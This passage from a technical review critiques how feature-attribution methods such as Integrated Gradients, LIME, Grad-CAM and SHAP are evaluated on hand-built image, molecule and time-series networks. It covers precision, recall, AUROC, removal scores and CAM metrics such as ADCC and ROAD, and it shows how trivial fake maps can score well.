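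LIME has a similar difficulty. For images, it first divides the picture into segments and gives every pixel in a segment the same value. Two common segmentation algorithms, Quickshift and Felzenszwalb, led to noticeably different scores on the same images and network. A user who wants detailed maps from LIME must already know which pixels belong together, which is something an attribution method is supposed to help discover.

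Grad-CAM and mask optimization have high recall but low precision. Grad-CAM's stretched maps spread attribution over neighbouring pixels. Mask optimization, here a version called extremal perturbation, searches for a region of fixed size that preserves the output, and Zhang and colleagues set that size to 10% of the image. If the winning colour filled 4% of the image, even a perfectly placed region would have a precision of 0.4 and an F1 of 0.57. A smaller region might have done better, but nobody knows the right size for real photographs.

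Neither method can show negative evidence, and neither can Guided Backpropagation or information bottleneck attribution (IBA), which limits how much information passes through an inner layer. All four therefore get zero for precision and recall on the negative pixels. Whether that is a fault depends on the output being explained. Pixels of a rival colour lower the winner's probability but don't change its count, so a map that explains the count should leave them blank.

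### LIME first, Integrated Gradients seventh

Zhang and colleagues also ranked the methods by insertion, deletion and Sensitivity-N. Sensitivity-N replaces N randomly chosen pixels, repeats this 100 times, and correlates the total attribution of the replaced pixels with the network's output. It then averages the correlations over different values of N. The table compares these rankings with the ranking by F1 on the positive pixels, using black as the baseline.

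| Method | F1 (positive pixels) | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| IBA | 2 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Mask optimization | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| DeepSHAP | 5 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Occlusion | 6 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 7 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Grad-CAM | 8 | 4 | 6 | 3 |

Integrated Gradients ranks seventh of eight by F1 but first by both insertion and deletion. IBA ranks second by F1 and last or next to last by every other metric.

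The likely reason is that the removal scores are computed on images containing colours the network was not built for. Besides its four colour detectors, the network has extra channels that switch on for any colour other than the patch colours and the background. These channels feed into the colour counts through random connections, to imitate the erratic behaviour of trained networks on unfamiliar images. Deletion paints removed pixels black, which is one of these unknown colours, and insertion starts from a black image.

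Suppose one pixel has the winning colour and another is background. Painting the first pixel black takes 1 off the winning count but adds 1 back through the random connections, so the count stays the same. Painting the background pixel black lowers the count by 3. The deletion score then favours a map that ranks the background pixel first, although the network never uses that pixel on a normal image.

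Integrated Gradients with a black baseline makes the same comparison. It divides the change in output from a black image among the pixels, so a background pixel gets credit for not being black, an unfamiliar colour. Occlusion also replaces pixels with black, and it ranks second by insertion. When a removal score and an attribution method use the same replacement colour, they may agree only because they share a fault.

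### How strong the evidence is

Zhang and colleagues support this explanation mainly by comparing two networks. In the first, which behaves unpredictably on unknown colours, they report rank correlations with F1 of 0.02 for insertion, 0.47 for deletion and 0.65 for Sensitivity-N. In the second, which they present as free of that effect, the correlations are 0.42, 0.61 and 0.81. With only eight methods, a rank correlation must exceed about 0.74 to be significant at the 5% level, and only the 0.81 for Sensitivity-N does.

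The comparison has other problems. The first set of correlations uses F1 on the positive pixels, and the second uses F1 on all coloured pixels with signs ignored. The deletion rankings are identical for both networks, so the rise from 0.47 to 0.61 must come entirely from the change of F1 ranking. The reported correlations also don't match the printed rankings. Recalculating them gives the following:

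| | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| First network, reported | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Second network, reported | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| First network, recalculated | −0.36 | −0.19 | 0.02 |
| Second network, recalculated | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| First network's removal rankings against the second's F1 ranking | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.40 |

If F1 with signs ignored would rank the methods the same way for both networks, the last row separates the effect of ignoring signs from the effect of changing the network. Most of the improvement then comes from ignoring signs. Only insertion improves much when the network changes, from 0.50 to 0.76, almost entirely because DeepSHAP moves from last place to first.

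It is also unclear whether the second network is free of the effect. The table of its results labels it that way, but the accompanying text describes a network with simpler weights that still reacts to unknown colours. The text also reports no significant improvement in the correlations. The random connections show how black pixels can make a removal score misleading, but the figures don't show how much of the disagreement these connections cause.

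The other hand-built network seems to give cleaner support. It counts white pixels on black and returns the remainder after division by 30, so black is the true background. Eleven entries, including a random map and a flat one, have correlations with F1 of 0.94 for insertion, 0.98 for deletion and 1.00 for Sensitivity-N. But because several removals can leave a remainder unchanged, Zhang and colleagues altered the scores. They change one pixel at a time and record a hit whenever the output changes, which happens exactly when the pixel is white. Insertion therefore counts how quickly a map finds the marked pixels, and its area is AUROC on a different scale:

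$$\text{insertion area} = \frac{s}{2} + (1-s)\times\text{AUROC}$$

where s is the share of white pixels. The best possible area in the results is 0.975, which implies that about 5% of the pixels are white. Grad-CAM's area of 0.883 then corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.90. The high correlations show two scores against the same mask agreeing with each other, which says little about removal scores in ordinary use.

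### Equal pixels and artificial weights

The reference also simplifies what the main network does. Every coloured pixel changes its own colour's count by 1, but after softmax, the effect on the probabilities depends on the colour. If the four colours have 5, 4, 2 and 1 pixels, the most common colour has a probability of 0.70. Removing one of its pixels lowers that to 0.46, while removing one from the second colour raises it to 0.83 and removing one from the third raises it only to 0.71. In an image with hundreds of coloured pixels, the counts usually differ by more, and all but the closest rival have almost no effect. DeepSHAP and Integrated Gradients explain the probability after softmax, so a map that correctly gave the third colour almost nothing would lose recall. Occlusion explains the count before softmax, so the F1 scores compare methods that explain different quantities.

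The speckled patches further disadvantage methods that produce smooth masks. Grad-CAM and mask optimization can outline a patch but can't pick out individual pixels inside it. This would reduce their precision less in a photograph, where neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object.

Results from hand-set weights may not carry over to trained networks either. Lee and colleagues tested both kinds on the same tasks. In one task, some features cancel the effect of others, and Integrated Gradients had a mean squared error of 0.175 on the hand-set network and 0.060 on trained ones. The hand-set network blocks the gradient completely when two features conflict, while training probably spreads the conflict over many units. In another task, where zero is a meaningful feature value, the error was 0.000 on the hand-set network and 0.345 on trained ones. The trained networks did not follow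 the rule perfectly, which explains some of the second difference but cannot explain the first. *AttributionLab* also includes maps of a network trained on real photographs, where different baselines again make Integrated Gradients highlight different objects. Those examples have no known correct answer, so they show only that this sensitivity to the baseline also occurs outside controlled tests.

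### Other tests with precision and recall

Brandt and colleagues found nearly the opposite ranking on their own hand-built network. Integrated Gradients came first by F1 and LIME tied for last. LIME marked nearly everything, with a recall of 0.91 and a precision of 0.03. Grad-CAM had high recall (0.82) and low precision (0.04), as it did on the colour network.

The two studies' rankings conflict less than they seem to. In Brandt and colleagues' images, the evidence consists of small patterns whose pixels differ in weight and sign. LIME's uniform segments suit these patterns much less than they suit patches of colour. Brandt and colleagues also note that darkening pixels, as Integrated Gradients does, is ideal for classes defined by the presence of a pattern, because a dark pixel in those classes does mean absence. In both studies, Integrated Gradients does well when its baseline represents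 absence to the network. None of the fourteen methods fully explained a class defined by the absence of a pattern.

Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern. Integrated Gradients had no measurable error on six of their seven hand-set tabular tasks with a reference answer. Most of those answers came from setting features to zero, so the method and the reference shared a baseline. Integrated Gradients did far worse on a language model they had trained to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared. It put 4% of the attribution on the trigger, while LIME put 37% there and removing one word at a time put all of it there. The method's straight path between two words passes through points that correspond to no word, much as its path from black passes through colours that the counting network does not recognise.

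In *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) apply precision and recall to explanations of networks trained on real photographs. They arrange four pictures in a two-by-two mosaic, two from the target class and two from other classes. Positive attribution on the target-class pictures counts as correct, and so does negative attribution on the others. Their recall is the share of attribution on the target-class pictures that is positive, so a map with one faint positive pixel on those pictures and nothing elsewhere gets a perfect F1. In *AttributionLab*, such a map would have a recall close to zero. The mosaics avoid artificial images, but the method assumes that the evidence a trained network uses is in the matching pictures, and it can't show which part of a picture the network uses.

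Removal scores are still common, and recent work repeats several of the warnings from the colour network. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review, also finds that removal scores usually disagree, and cites Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong explanation that beats leading methods on existing metrics. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) prefers deletion to insertion because the first few inserted pixels influence the insertion score too much. Those pixels are also shown to the network against an almost entirely artificial background. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, adds that scores depend on the size of the removed patches, what replaces them, and whether the researcher tracks the predicted or the true class.

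One response is to vary the replacement. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) optimizes maps directly for insertion and deletion, and evaluates them with two replacements because the scores are sensitive to that choice. On the colour network, a map optimized with black pixels alone would highlight the background.

*ConEx* (2026) instead supplements the usual scores with FunnyBirds, a set of artificial bird images made for removing whole parts such as a beak or a wing. An image without a beak is a less unusual input for the network than one full of black pixels. The change in the network's output when a part is removed gives that part's reference value, so a part that doesn't affect the output gets no credit. But the reference values cover only five kinds of parts, so they can't be used to distinguish a map that highlights the relevant edge of a wing from one that highlights the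 whole wing.

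## Area under the curve: molecules and time series

AUROC needs no cut-off, unlike an ordinary F1 score, and it isn't affected by scaling as the soft F1 score in *AttributionLab* is. Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) use it in *WOMBAT* to test explanations of graph neural networks, which represent a molecule as atoms joined by bonds. They set the weights by hand, as Zhang and colleagues did for images, so they know which features the model uses.

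### Fourteen networks, one motif each

Each of the 14 networks detects one arrangement of atoms, called a motif. For example, the twelfth motif is a carbon bonded to one hydrogen, double-bonded to an oxygen, and bonded to one other atom. Hydrogens are not separate nodes in the graph, so this motif has three nodes. None of the motifs contains a ring, because networks of this type can't detect rings reliably.

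In each layer, an atom receives a message from every neighbour. The message is a product of three numbers, which are all positive only if the sender, the receiver and the bond have the right type. The atom adds up its messages and subtracts a constant. If the constant is 2, for example, the result is positive only if at least three neighbours match. Later layers combine these partial matches into larger ones.

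The last step, called the readout, checks whether any atom meets all the conditions for the motif. Let p_i be the product of atom i's final activations, which is positive only if it does. Matuszek and colleagues tried two readouts:

$$r_1 = \max_i\, p_i, \qquad r_2 = 1 - \prod_i \max(0,\, 1 - p_i)$$

The maximum readout r₁ can take any positive value, while the bounded readout r₂ never exceeds 1. The networks made no errors on millions of molecules from PubChem, a public database. In every case, more than five million of these molecules did not contain the motif.

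To test the explanations, the researchers drew up to 10,000 molecules with each motif and up to 10,000 without it. Up to half of the molecules without the motif shared much of its local structure. Some motifs are rare, and only 24 molecules in the database contained the third one. The mask marks every atom of every occurrence of the motif. The researchers computed AUROC and average precision for each molecule with the motif, then averaged each metric over those molecules. They also applied a strict criterion, which a method meets for a motif only if its AUROC is exactly 1 on every molecule containing that motif.

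### High averages and few perfect methods

Three of the methods are specific to graphs. SubgraphX searches for one connected group of atoms, GNNExplainer optimizes a mask for each molecule, and PGExplainer trains a small network to score the bonds. The table shows each method's means over the 14 motifs and the number of motifs it passed.

| Method | AUROC, r₁ | AUROC, r₂ | Average precision, r₁ | Average precision, r₂ | Motifs passed, r₁ | Motifs passed, r₂ |
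|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.971 | 0.999 | 0.962 | 0.999 | 1 | 11 |
| SHAP (sampled) | 0.987 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 2 | 2 |
| Plain gradient | 0.972 | 0.500 | 0.963 | 0.343 | 1 | 0 |
| Input times gradient | 0.971 | 0.500 | 0.962 | 0.343 | 1 | 0 |
| SubgraphX | 0.899 | 0.894 | 0.816 | 0.812 | 0 | 0 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.534 | 0.536 | 0.402 | 0.404 | 0 | 1 |
| PGExplainer | 0.536 | 0.536 | 0.404 | 0.404 | 0 | 0 |

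With the bounded readout, Integrated Gradients and SHAP differ by only 0.01 in mean AUROC, but Integrated Gradients passes the strict test on 11 motifs and SHAP on two. On the third motif, SHAP has a mean AUROC of 0.964 but ranks the atoms perfectly in only 3 of 22 molecules. A single misplaced atom lowers the mean AUROC only slightly but is enough to fail the strict test.

The strict test was also harder for Integrated Gradients than for SHAP, because SHAP is slow and the researchers ran it on at most 100 molecules per motif. Integrated Gradients failed the first motif because of 39 molecules out of 7,660. On a random 100 of them, it would have passed about 60% of the time. SHAP's two passes are therefore weaker evidence than they look. Across all motifs, Integrated Gradients ranked the atoms perfectly in all but 214 of about 99,000 molecules. SHAP's rankings improved with more random samples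 per molecule.

The readout matters more than the choice between these two methods. With the bounded readout, the plain gradient and input times gradient return zero for every atom. If a molecule contains the motif, one factor in the product has reached zero, and software treats its slope there as zero, so small changes to the input appear to have no effect. With the maximum readout, these methods work, but if a molecule contains several copies of the motif, the gradient flows back to only one. A map that finds one of two equal copies and gives zero to everything else has an AUROC of 0.75. The missed copy counts as an error because the mask includes both, although one would be enough to produce the output.

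PGExplainer gets low scores because it rates a bond from the final activations of the two atoms the bond connects. In these networks, most atoms have no activation left by the last layer, so relevant and irrelevant bonds look the same. GNNExplainer's failure is harder to explain. None of the 50,000 settings tried on one molecule with the fourteenth motif produced a correct explanation.

### A network that makes Integrated Gradients leak

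Integrated Gradients made most of its errors with the bounded readout on the fourth motif, where it misranked atoms in 15% of molecules. This motif contains a nitrogen bonded to three carbons. In some molecules, the same nitrogen is also bonded to a fourth carbon outside the motif. The network has separate units for nitrogens with three and four carbons, so it gives the right answer with or without the fourth carbon.

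Integrated Gradients, however, scales all the features up from zero together. Each message is a product of three scaled numbers, so at 97% of full strength the unit for four carbons has an activation of 4 × 0.97³ − 3 = 0.65 instead of 1. At that point, strengthening the signal from the extra carbon raises the activation and, through later layers, the output. The extra carbon therefore gets credit for an effect that occurs only at inputs that don't represent any molecule.

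Matuszek and colleagues then built a network to make the problem worse. It uses six layers to detect the twelfth motif, for which the original network needs only one. An extra signal, active in every atom that has a neighbour, passes through the first five layers and helps carry the useful signals forward. The answers stay the same on real molecules. But along the path from zero, neighbouring atoms now influence the output, so Integrated Gradients spreads its attribution over them.

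The share of perfectly ranked molecules fell from 100% to 7.6%, while mean AUROC fell only from 1.00 to 0.97. This motif's three atoms make up about a seventh of an average molecule, so a typical molecule has 18 other atoms and 54 pairs of a relevant and an irrelevant atom. At an AUROC of 0.97, fewer than two of those pairs are in the wrong order. AUROC doesn't measure how much attribution leaked, but noise mass would.

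PGExplainer showed the same pattern on another version of the network. Its mean AUROC was 0.983, but its rankings were perfect for only 5% of molecules. Both networks were designed to cause failures, and Matuszek and colleagues don't claim that trained networks cause them as often.

### Molecules without the motif

AUROC compares relevant atoms with irrelevant ones, so it is undefined if a molecule has only one kind. Matuszek and colleagues left out molecules made up entirely of the motif, such as 2 of the 24 with the third motif. For molecules without the motif, they used an outlier test instead. Let Q₁ and Q₃ be the values that cut off the lowest and highest quarters of a molecule's attributions. A map passes if every attribution lies between

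$$Q_1 - 1.5\,(Q_3 - Q_1) \qquad \text{and} \qquad Q_3 + 1.5\,(Q_3 - Q_1)$$

The test assumes that no atom should stand out when there is nothing to find. Every method tested passed, except that PGExplainer failed on one molecule out of 140,000. But a method that returns zero for every atom would also pass, and random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 would nearly always pass, since the limits would be about −0.5 and 1.5. The test can detect a false alarm on a few atoms, but passing it is little evidence that a method works.

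A faithful map can also fail the outlier test. The researchers built another network, using a standard type of layer, to detect molecules that contain both fluorine and a carbon–oxygen double bond. Integrated Gradients passed the test on only 15% of the molecules that lacked the full combination. Many of these molecules contained one of the two parts, which raises the network's output, so a faithful map should highlight that part.

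On molecules with both parts, the plain gradient had the highest mean AUROC (0.788, compared with 0.708 for Integrated Gradients), partly because it was the only method to assign importance to the oxygen. Matuszek and colleagues consider this accidental because the gradient came from the input entries for other elements, and the entry for oxygen had a gradient of zero.

An AUROC of 0.5 is also ambiguous. It can come from a flat map with equal values everywhere, from random values, or from a method that ranks half the molecules perfectly and the other half in reverse. Average precision separates the first two, but it scores the flat map lower even though neither contains any information. In a molecule with 3 relevant atoms out of 21, the flat map scores 3/21 = 0.14, as the collapsed methods did in *WOMBAT*, while random orderings average 0.26 by Bestgen's formula.

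### What a perfect ranking guarantees

Matuszek and colleagues defend AUROC by arguing that an explanation with the wrong ranking has failed at something fundamental. If AUROC is 1, some cut-off separates the relevant atoms from the rest. They prove that, in their networks with the bounded readout, removing the atoms above that cut-off changes the output from 1 to 0, while keeping only those atoms leaves it at 1. No other selection can do better on either removal score.

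They accept that an AUROC of 1 does not guarantee a perfect explanation, because AUROC ignores the margins between attributions. If the relevant atoms have a value of 0.501 and the others 0.499, the score is still 1, but a chemist would see a uniformly coloured molecule. The right cut-off can also differ between molecules, and it is unknown without the mask.

The argument for checking the ranking first is sound for these networks, where every atom of a single motif is necessary and all matter equally. It would be weaker for a network that gives some atoms much more weight. Matuszek and colleagues advise against using their benchmark as a league table and recommend studying individual failures instead. The strict criterion helps with this because it identifies the molecules worth examining.

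### Five relevant steps out of a hundred

In a time series, the relevant part may be a short event in a long recording, and AUROC then penalizes false alarms much less. For example, in a series of 100 time steps, 5 of them relevant, an explanation might rank some irrelevant steps first, then the five relevant ones, then the rest.

| Irrelevant steps ranked first | AUROC | Average precision | Top-5 overlap |
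|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.00 |

If the five highest-ranked steps are all false alarms and the five relevant steps come next, each relevant step still outranks 90 of the 95 irrelevant ones, so AUROC is 90/95 = 0.95. Average precision is (1/6 + 2/7 + 3/8 + 4/9 + 5/10)/5 = 0.35.

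Another explanation ranks four relevant steps first but puts the fifth last. Its AUROC is only 0.80, because the missed step ranks below all 95 irrelevant ones, while its average precision is (4 + 5/100)/5 = 0.81. It therefore scores lower than the explanation with five false alarms on AUROC but higher on average precision.

*Metrics reloaded* lists AUROC's neglect of precision as a drawback when one class is rare, and software guides often recommend average precision in such cases. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* disputes that rarity is a good reason to prefer average precision. It proves that swapping any two wrongly ordered neighbours in the ranking raises AUROC by the same amount, whereas average precision gives more weight to the top of the list.

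In the series above, any such swap adds 1/(5 × 95) = 0.002 to AUROC. Moving the first relevant step from rank 2 to rank 1 adds 0.1 to average precision, while moving the last one from rank 51 to rank 50 adds only 0.0004. The choice between the two metrics should therefore depend on which mistakes matter most. Average precision suits an engineer who will inspect only the highlighted moments, while an auditor who must not miss any reading the model used has more reason to prefer AUROC.

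*WOMBAT* shows how much the share of relevant features affects average precision. With the maximum readout, SubgraphX had similar AUROCs on the third and thirteenth motifs (0.916 and 0.905). Its average precision was 0.929 on the third, where 68% of atoms were relevant, but 0.720 on the thirteenth, where 14% were. When most features are relevant, ranking errors can lower average precision less than AUROC. Integrated Gradients had an AUROC of 0.995 on the fifth motif but an average precision that rounds to 1.000. If there are fifteen relevant atoms and two irrelevant ones, and one irrelevant atom outranks the last two relevant ones, AUROC falls to 0.93 but average precision only to 0.99.

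### When two scores favour opposite classes

Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, tested whether removal scores and precision–recall scores agree on which class a method explains better. They generated 150-step series from random noise and added a level shift, pulse, sine wave or rising trend to each at a random position.

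In half the datasets, the pattern was twice as strong in class 1 as in class 0. In the other half, it was 60 steps long instead of 30. This gave eight datasets, each with 1,000 series for training and 300 for testing. The researchers trained ResNet and InceptionTime networks and explained their predictions with the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and occlusion.

To compare attributions with the mask, they used the area under the precision–recall curve (AUC-PR). They rescaled it for chance, as xaitimesynth does, to make patterns of different lengths comparable (AUC-PR′). The chance level is m/d, the share of relevant steps. Their removal score replaces steps with zero or noise, once from the highest attribution down and once from the lowest up. It averages the difference in the network's confidence between the two orders, and a higher score is better.

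AUC-PR′ favoured class 1, which has the stronger or longer pattern, on seven of the eight datasets, while the removal score favoured class 0 on six. For individual series, the average rank correlation between the two scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.29, depending on the dataset and class. Baer and colleagues conclude that removal scores don't reliably show whether an explanation found the right part of a series.

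Their results also show that the reversal depends heavily on the network. The next table averages the published removal scores over the three methods and two replacements. It leaves out the level shifts, where the two kinds of score agreed.

| Dataset | ResNet, class 0 | ResNet, class 1 | InceptionTime, class 0 | InceptionTime, class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse, different strength | 0.54 | −0.08 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
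| Sine, different strength | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Trend, different strength | 0.43 | −0.04 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| Pulse, different length | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| Sine, different length | 0.56 | −0.01 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Trend, different length | 0.17 | −0.08 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

ResNet's removal scores are better for class 0 on all six datasets, while InceptionTime's are better for class 1 on four. AUC-PR′, averaged over the three methods, is better for class 1 on all six datasets for both networks. One possible reason is that a two-class network must predict one of the classes even when the pattern is gone. If it predicts class 1 by default, deleting the pattern from a class 1 series will not lower its confidence, however accurate the explanation is. Running the networks on pure noise would test this.

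Other removal scores might avoid a default class. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) compares two scores. AUC Difference ranks steps by absolute attribution and replaces the removed steps with values from a series of the opposite class. InterpretTime ignores steps with zero or negative attributions and draws its replacements from a chosen distribution. *TimeSliver* (2026) uses AUC-PR for synthetic series and a removal test for real ones. The removal test retrains four kinds of network on the highest-ranked steps and averages their accuracies.

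The problem may also lie in the mask. Baer and colleagues point out that a network might recognize a level shift by its edges, while the mask marks the whole window. With a window of 60 steps out of 150, an explanation that correctly ranked the ten steps nearest the edges first and ordered the rest at random would have an AUC-PR′ of only about 0.28.

The researchers appear to have standardized each series to a standard deviation of 1, which creates a less obvious problem because it shrinks the background noise more when the pattern is strong. For the sine waves of different strength, the noise outside the window would have a standard deviation of about 0.91 in class 0 and 0.75 in class 1. A network could use that difference to tell the classes apart, and an explanation that correctly showed this would score lower for highlighting time steps outside the mask. Baer warns about such shortcuts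 in the paper on the xaitimesynth package.

### Flat maps and squared error in xaitimesynth

The package, released in March 2026, collects eight measures that compare an explanation with a mask. Seven are AUROC, AUC-PR, the pointing game, top-k overlap with k set to the size of the mask, the share of attribution inside the mask, squared error, and mean absolute error. The eighth, normalized attribution correspondence, comes from research on eye movements. It subtracts the map's mean from each attribution, divides by the standard deviation, and averages the results over the relevant steps.

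This last measure ignores the scale of the map but depends on the relative sizes of its values. Its highest possible value depends on the length of the pattern, because it equals the Pearson correlation between the map and the mask, multiplied by √((d − m)/m). A perfect map scores 4.36 if 5% of the steps are relevant and 1.53 if 30% are, so raw scores for short and long patterns aren't comparable.

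The package's AUC-PR gives tied maps too high a score because it starts the curve at a precision of 1 and joins the points with straight lines. For a map with equal values everywhere, the only other point is at a recall of 1 and a precision of m/d, so the area is (1 + m/d)/2. After rescaling for chance, this map scores 0.5, halfway between chance and perfection. In the series with five relevant steps, an explanation that ranks them sixth to tenth gets only 0.37 from the same code. With straight lines, the collapsed maps in *WOMBAT* would have averaged 0.67 instead of 0.343.

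AUROC is undefined for a series in which no step or every step is relevant, but xaitimesynth assigns such series 0.5. If half the series contain no pattern, an explanation that is perfect on the other half averages 0.75. Leaving those series out, as Matuszek and colleagues did with whole-motif molecules, would give 1.00.

Squared error against a mask can be lower for a flat map than for one whose peaks are all in the right place. In the series with five relevant steps, suppose one map assigns 1 to each of them and random values between 0 and 0.5 to the rest, so every peak is at least twice as high as the background. Two flat maps assign the same value to every step, 0.05 in one and 0 in the other.

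| Map | AUROC | Average precision | Squared error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct peaks with background noise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.079 |
| 0.05 everywhere | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.048 |
| 0 everywhere | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.050 |

A map of zeros is wrong only about the five relevant steps, so its error is 5/100. The map with peaks is slightly wrong about the other 95, and those small errors add up. In general, the best flat map gives every step the value m/d and has an error of

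$$\frac{m}{d}\Big(1 - \frac{m}{d}\Big)$$

which approaches zero as relevant steps become rarer. To beat it here, a map with perfect peaks needs a background with a root-mean-square value below 0.22. Mean absolute error is harsher still, at about 0.24 for the map with peaks and 0.05 for the map of zeros.

The package's guide, xaitimesynth's *Evaluation Metrics for Feature Attributions*, recommends scaling attributions to between 0 and 1 before using either error. The maps above are already in that range. For maps with negative values, the usual scaling, which stretches the values to run from 0 to 1, can increase the error. If four relevant steps have an attribution of 1, the fifth has −0.5 and the background is zero, this scaling moves the background up to 0.33. The squared error is then 0.116, more than twice that of the map of zeros. Taking absolute values first reduces it to 0.0025.

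Comparing shares of attribution avoids the preference for flat maps in this example. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) uses two such measures, along with a version of AUROC for images and time series. The similarity score scales the map and the reference so that each sums to 1, then adds up the smaller of the two values at every step. The map with peaks scores about 0.17 and the map with 0.05 everywhere scores 0.05. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, is also better for the map with peaks, at 1.75 against 3.00 (lower is better). Background noise still worsens both scores, though it has no effect on AUROC.

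## Class activation maps: scores that see only order

Class activation map methods, such as Grad-CAM, compute far fewer values than an image has pixels, so their maps are blurred even when they find the right object. Researchers mostly evaluate these maps on photographs, which have no reference answer, using scores developed for the purpose. Some of these scores reward a map for highlighting everything, and others measure only how the map ranks the pixels.

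### Forty-nine cells for fifty thousand pixels

All these methods add up the pattern maps of one layer and discard negative results:

$$L = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k A_k\Big)$$

A_k is the k-th pattern map, and w_k is the weight of that pattern for the class. Suppose one cell responds to beaks at a strength of 0.8 and to grass at 0.5, and the weights for "bird" are 2 and −1. The cell's value is 1.6 − 0.5 = 1.1. A cell with only the grass would get −0.5, which ReLU turns into zero. The methods differ mainly in how they compute the weights. Grad-CAM uses average gradients, Grad-CAM++ counts some locations more heavily in that average, and Score-CAM masks the image with each pattern map and records how the network's confidence changes.

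For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the last convolutional layer typically has a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each covering 1,024 pixels, or 14 by 14 cells, each covering 256. Stretching the grid over the image smooths the transitions between cells but adds no detail.

How much this blur hurts a score depends on the metric and the size of the object. Suppose a 7 by 7 map gives 1 to every cell that the object touches and 0 to the rest, with no smoothing. One square object is 16 by 16 pixels and lies inside a single cell. Another is 128 by 128 pixels and touches a block of 5 by 5 cells.

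| Object | AUROC | Mask F1 | Noise mass (lower is better) | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 by 16 pixels | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 128 by 128 pixels | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.36 | 0.80 |

The blur around the small object barely lowers AUROC because the 768 surplus pixels are few compared with the 49,920 irrelevant ones. The other three metrics compare the surplus with the highlighted area, three quarters of which lies outside the object. For the large object, the surplus is 27% of all irrelevant pixels but a smaller share of the highlighted area, so AUROC is lower and the other scores are better.

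### How half brightness beats Average Drop and ADCC

Average Drop multiplies the image by its map, so that only the highlighted parts stay visible, and measures how much confidence the network loses. With y for the confidence on the full image and o for the confidence on the masked one,

$$\text{AD} = \frac{\max(0,\; y - o)}{y}$$

averaged over many images. A fall from 0.8 to 0.6 is a drop of 25%. Lower is better, so the safest way to get a good score is to hide nothing.

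Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, showed this with Fake-CAM, which gives every pixel a 1 except for a 0 in the top left corner. On ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, Fake-CAM had an Average Drop of 0.15% with the VGG-16 network. Score-CAM, the best real method, had 26%, and Grad-CAM had 66%.

Their remedy, ADCC, combines Average Drop with two other measures. Complexity (Com) is the average value of the map, so it is low when the map highlights little. Coherency (Coh) is the correlation between the map and a second map made from the masked image, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. ADCC is the harmonic mean

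$$\text{ADCC} = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{\text{Coh}} + \dfrac{1}{1-\text{Com}} + \dfrac{1}{1-\text{AD}}}$$

which is low if any one of the three parts is poor. Fake-CAM has a complexity of almost 1, so its ADCC is almost zero. But complexity can also decide the order of real methods. On ResNeXt-101, Grad-CAM had the largest drop and the lowest coherency of the four real methods tested, and still had the best ADCC (0.776), because the average value of its maps was only about half that of the others.

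Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, found a simple way around ADCC. Their fake map gives every pixel 0.5, apart from one pixel at 0 and one at 1. Multiplying an image by this map roughly halves its brightness or contrast, and networks often still recognize the object. Complexity is 0.5, and coherency is perfect because the fake method returns the same map for every image. If the network loses no confidence,

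$$\text{ADCC} = \frac{3}{1 + 2 + 1} = 0.75$$

and with a drop of 10% it is still 0.73. Poppi and colleagues' real methods scored between 0.70 and 0.77 on a network called ResNet-18. An even darker fake could do better. If a network kept 70% of its confidence at a fifth of the brightness, a map of 0.2 everywhere would score 0.82.

On 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks, the half-brightness map got Average Drop and ADCC values comparable to those of real methods. Papers still report both scores. *JAFAR* (2025), which proposes a way to sharpen low-resolution network features, reports them for Grad-CAM maps. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) repeats the warning about Fake-CAM but still uses ADCC as one of its three main measures.

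### ROAD and the eighth root

ROAD (remove and debias), which Rong, Leemann and colleagues introduced in 2022, compares the network's confidence under two removal orders, least relevant first and most relevant first, as Baer and colleagues' score for time series does:

$$\text{ROAD} = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k \in K}\Big(f(X_{\text{least},k}) - f(X_{\text{most},k})\Big)$$

Here f is the confidence, and X with a subscript is the image after removing a share k of its pixels in the given order. Domeniconi and colleagues used shares of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. ROAD blends removed pixels into their surroundings and adds a little noise to avoid unnatural black patches. The half-brightness map does badly because nearly all its pixels are tied, so both orders are arbitrary and the difference stays near zero.

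ROAD barely penalizes blur at these four shares. A fifth of a 224 by 224 image is about 10,000 pixels. Suppose a network relies on a shape of 256 pixels. Any map that ranks the whole shape in its top fifth removes it at the first step when the highest-ranked pixels go first, and never removes it when the lowest-ranked go first. A 7 by 7 map with the cell containing the shape among its top nine would therefore score about the same as an exact outline.

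Domeniconi and colleagues' own proposal, ARCC, puts ROAD in the place of Average Drop:

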